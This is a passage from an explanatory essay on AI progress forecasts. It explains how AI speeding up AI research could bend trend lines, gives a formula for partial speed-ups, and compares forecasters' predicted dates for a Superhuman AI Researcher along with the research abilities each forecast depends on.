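A constant speed-up makes a trend line steeper but leaves it straight. The line bends upward if better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, so that the speed-up keeps growing. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and the pace doubles again each time AI advances by what used to take two years. The first such advance takes 12 months, the next takes six, then three, then one and a half. Any number of these advances would take less than 24 months in total.

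No real process can continue like that, so the forecast depends on what stops it. Research consists of several activities, and AI may speed up only some of them. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half the work is writing code and the other half is waiting for experiments on a limited number of chips, even instant coding can only double the pace. METR looked for such limits in computing power, data and ideas for better algorithms, and found none likely to prevent further progress within a year. But METR's view changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of these limits.

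A modest speed-up in overall progress is a strong result because, by the same formula, it can require a much larger speed-up in the part of the work that AI does. For S to reach 1.7 when f is one half, AI has to make its half of the work almost six times as fast.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take 1.7 as the speed-up that METR's study attributes to AI. This fits METR's figures, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as an AI system that a company would rather have working alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without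 AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

These dates come from several methods. One extends the growth in staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them, which gives mid-2028. Another extends Anthropic's ratings of how automated its research is, which gives late 2027. A third uses the existing model but keeps only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those futures is February 2027.

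That last method may mislead, because it forecasts from only the small fraction of the model's futures that fit the surprise, and the surprise may mean that the model is wrong in some other way. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and came to no firm conclusion. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from Anthropic.

Forecasts based on time horizons can make a similar mistake by counting the speed-up from AI twice. METR's 3.6-month doubling time comes from models that companies built with the help of AI, so it already includes the speed-up so far. The dates in the first table would move earlier only if the speed-up grew further. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon would reach a working year after 17 months instead of 22, or after 29 months if each took 10% longer.

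### The ability each forecast is waiting for

| Forecaster | Forecast | Ability in question |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (March 2026) | 10% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 | research judgement and creativity |
| AI Futures Project (November) | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | research taste |
| Mowshowitz (November) | the same milestone in 2027, somewhat under 50% | research taste |
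| Dwarkesh Patel (November) | AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 | carrying skill in mathematics over to AI research |
| Ege Erdil (November) | 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation | coherence over long work, plus enough experiments |

Research taste is the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. The AI Futures Project extends the recent growth in models' taste in a straight line and forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher by the second half of 2027. Taste is much harder to check than a time horizon. In the median simulated future that fits the 1.7 speed-up, models already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. That starting point may be too high, which would make the forecast date too early. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful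 that autumn, and OpenAI's researchers still credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind their latest models.

Cotra thought in March that full automation was much more likely within three to five years than by December, because AI was still worse than people at judgement and creativity. But she no longer saw a solid trend that could rule out full automation by December, as she had in January. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the AI Futures Project is revising its forecasts too far too fast, but would be surprised if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

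Earlier in 2026, Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects it sooner, and in a November essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. AI has solved mathematical problems that had defeated the best people for decades. But a program can check a finished proof, so Patel's argument depends on this skill carrying over to choosing research directions, which no program can check. The evidence for that kind of carry-over is mixed.

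Erdil gave the 2040 estimate in a debate that Patel published two weeks later. On Patel's podcast in 2025, Erdil had argued that AI still lacked several abilities, such as staying coherent over long pieces of work, and that research needs computing power for experiments as well as clever researchers. This means that f in the formula above stays well below 1, so faster thinking alone can't produce an explosion.

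Erdil is also forecasting a different milestone. AI could take over AI research in 2027 and still take until 2040 to automate the rest of the economy, if robots, factories and experiments outside computing improve slowly. The AI Futures Project expects a much shorter interval, because it thinks superhuman AI researchers would quickly build AI that can do all other white-collar work.
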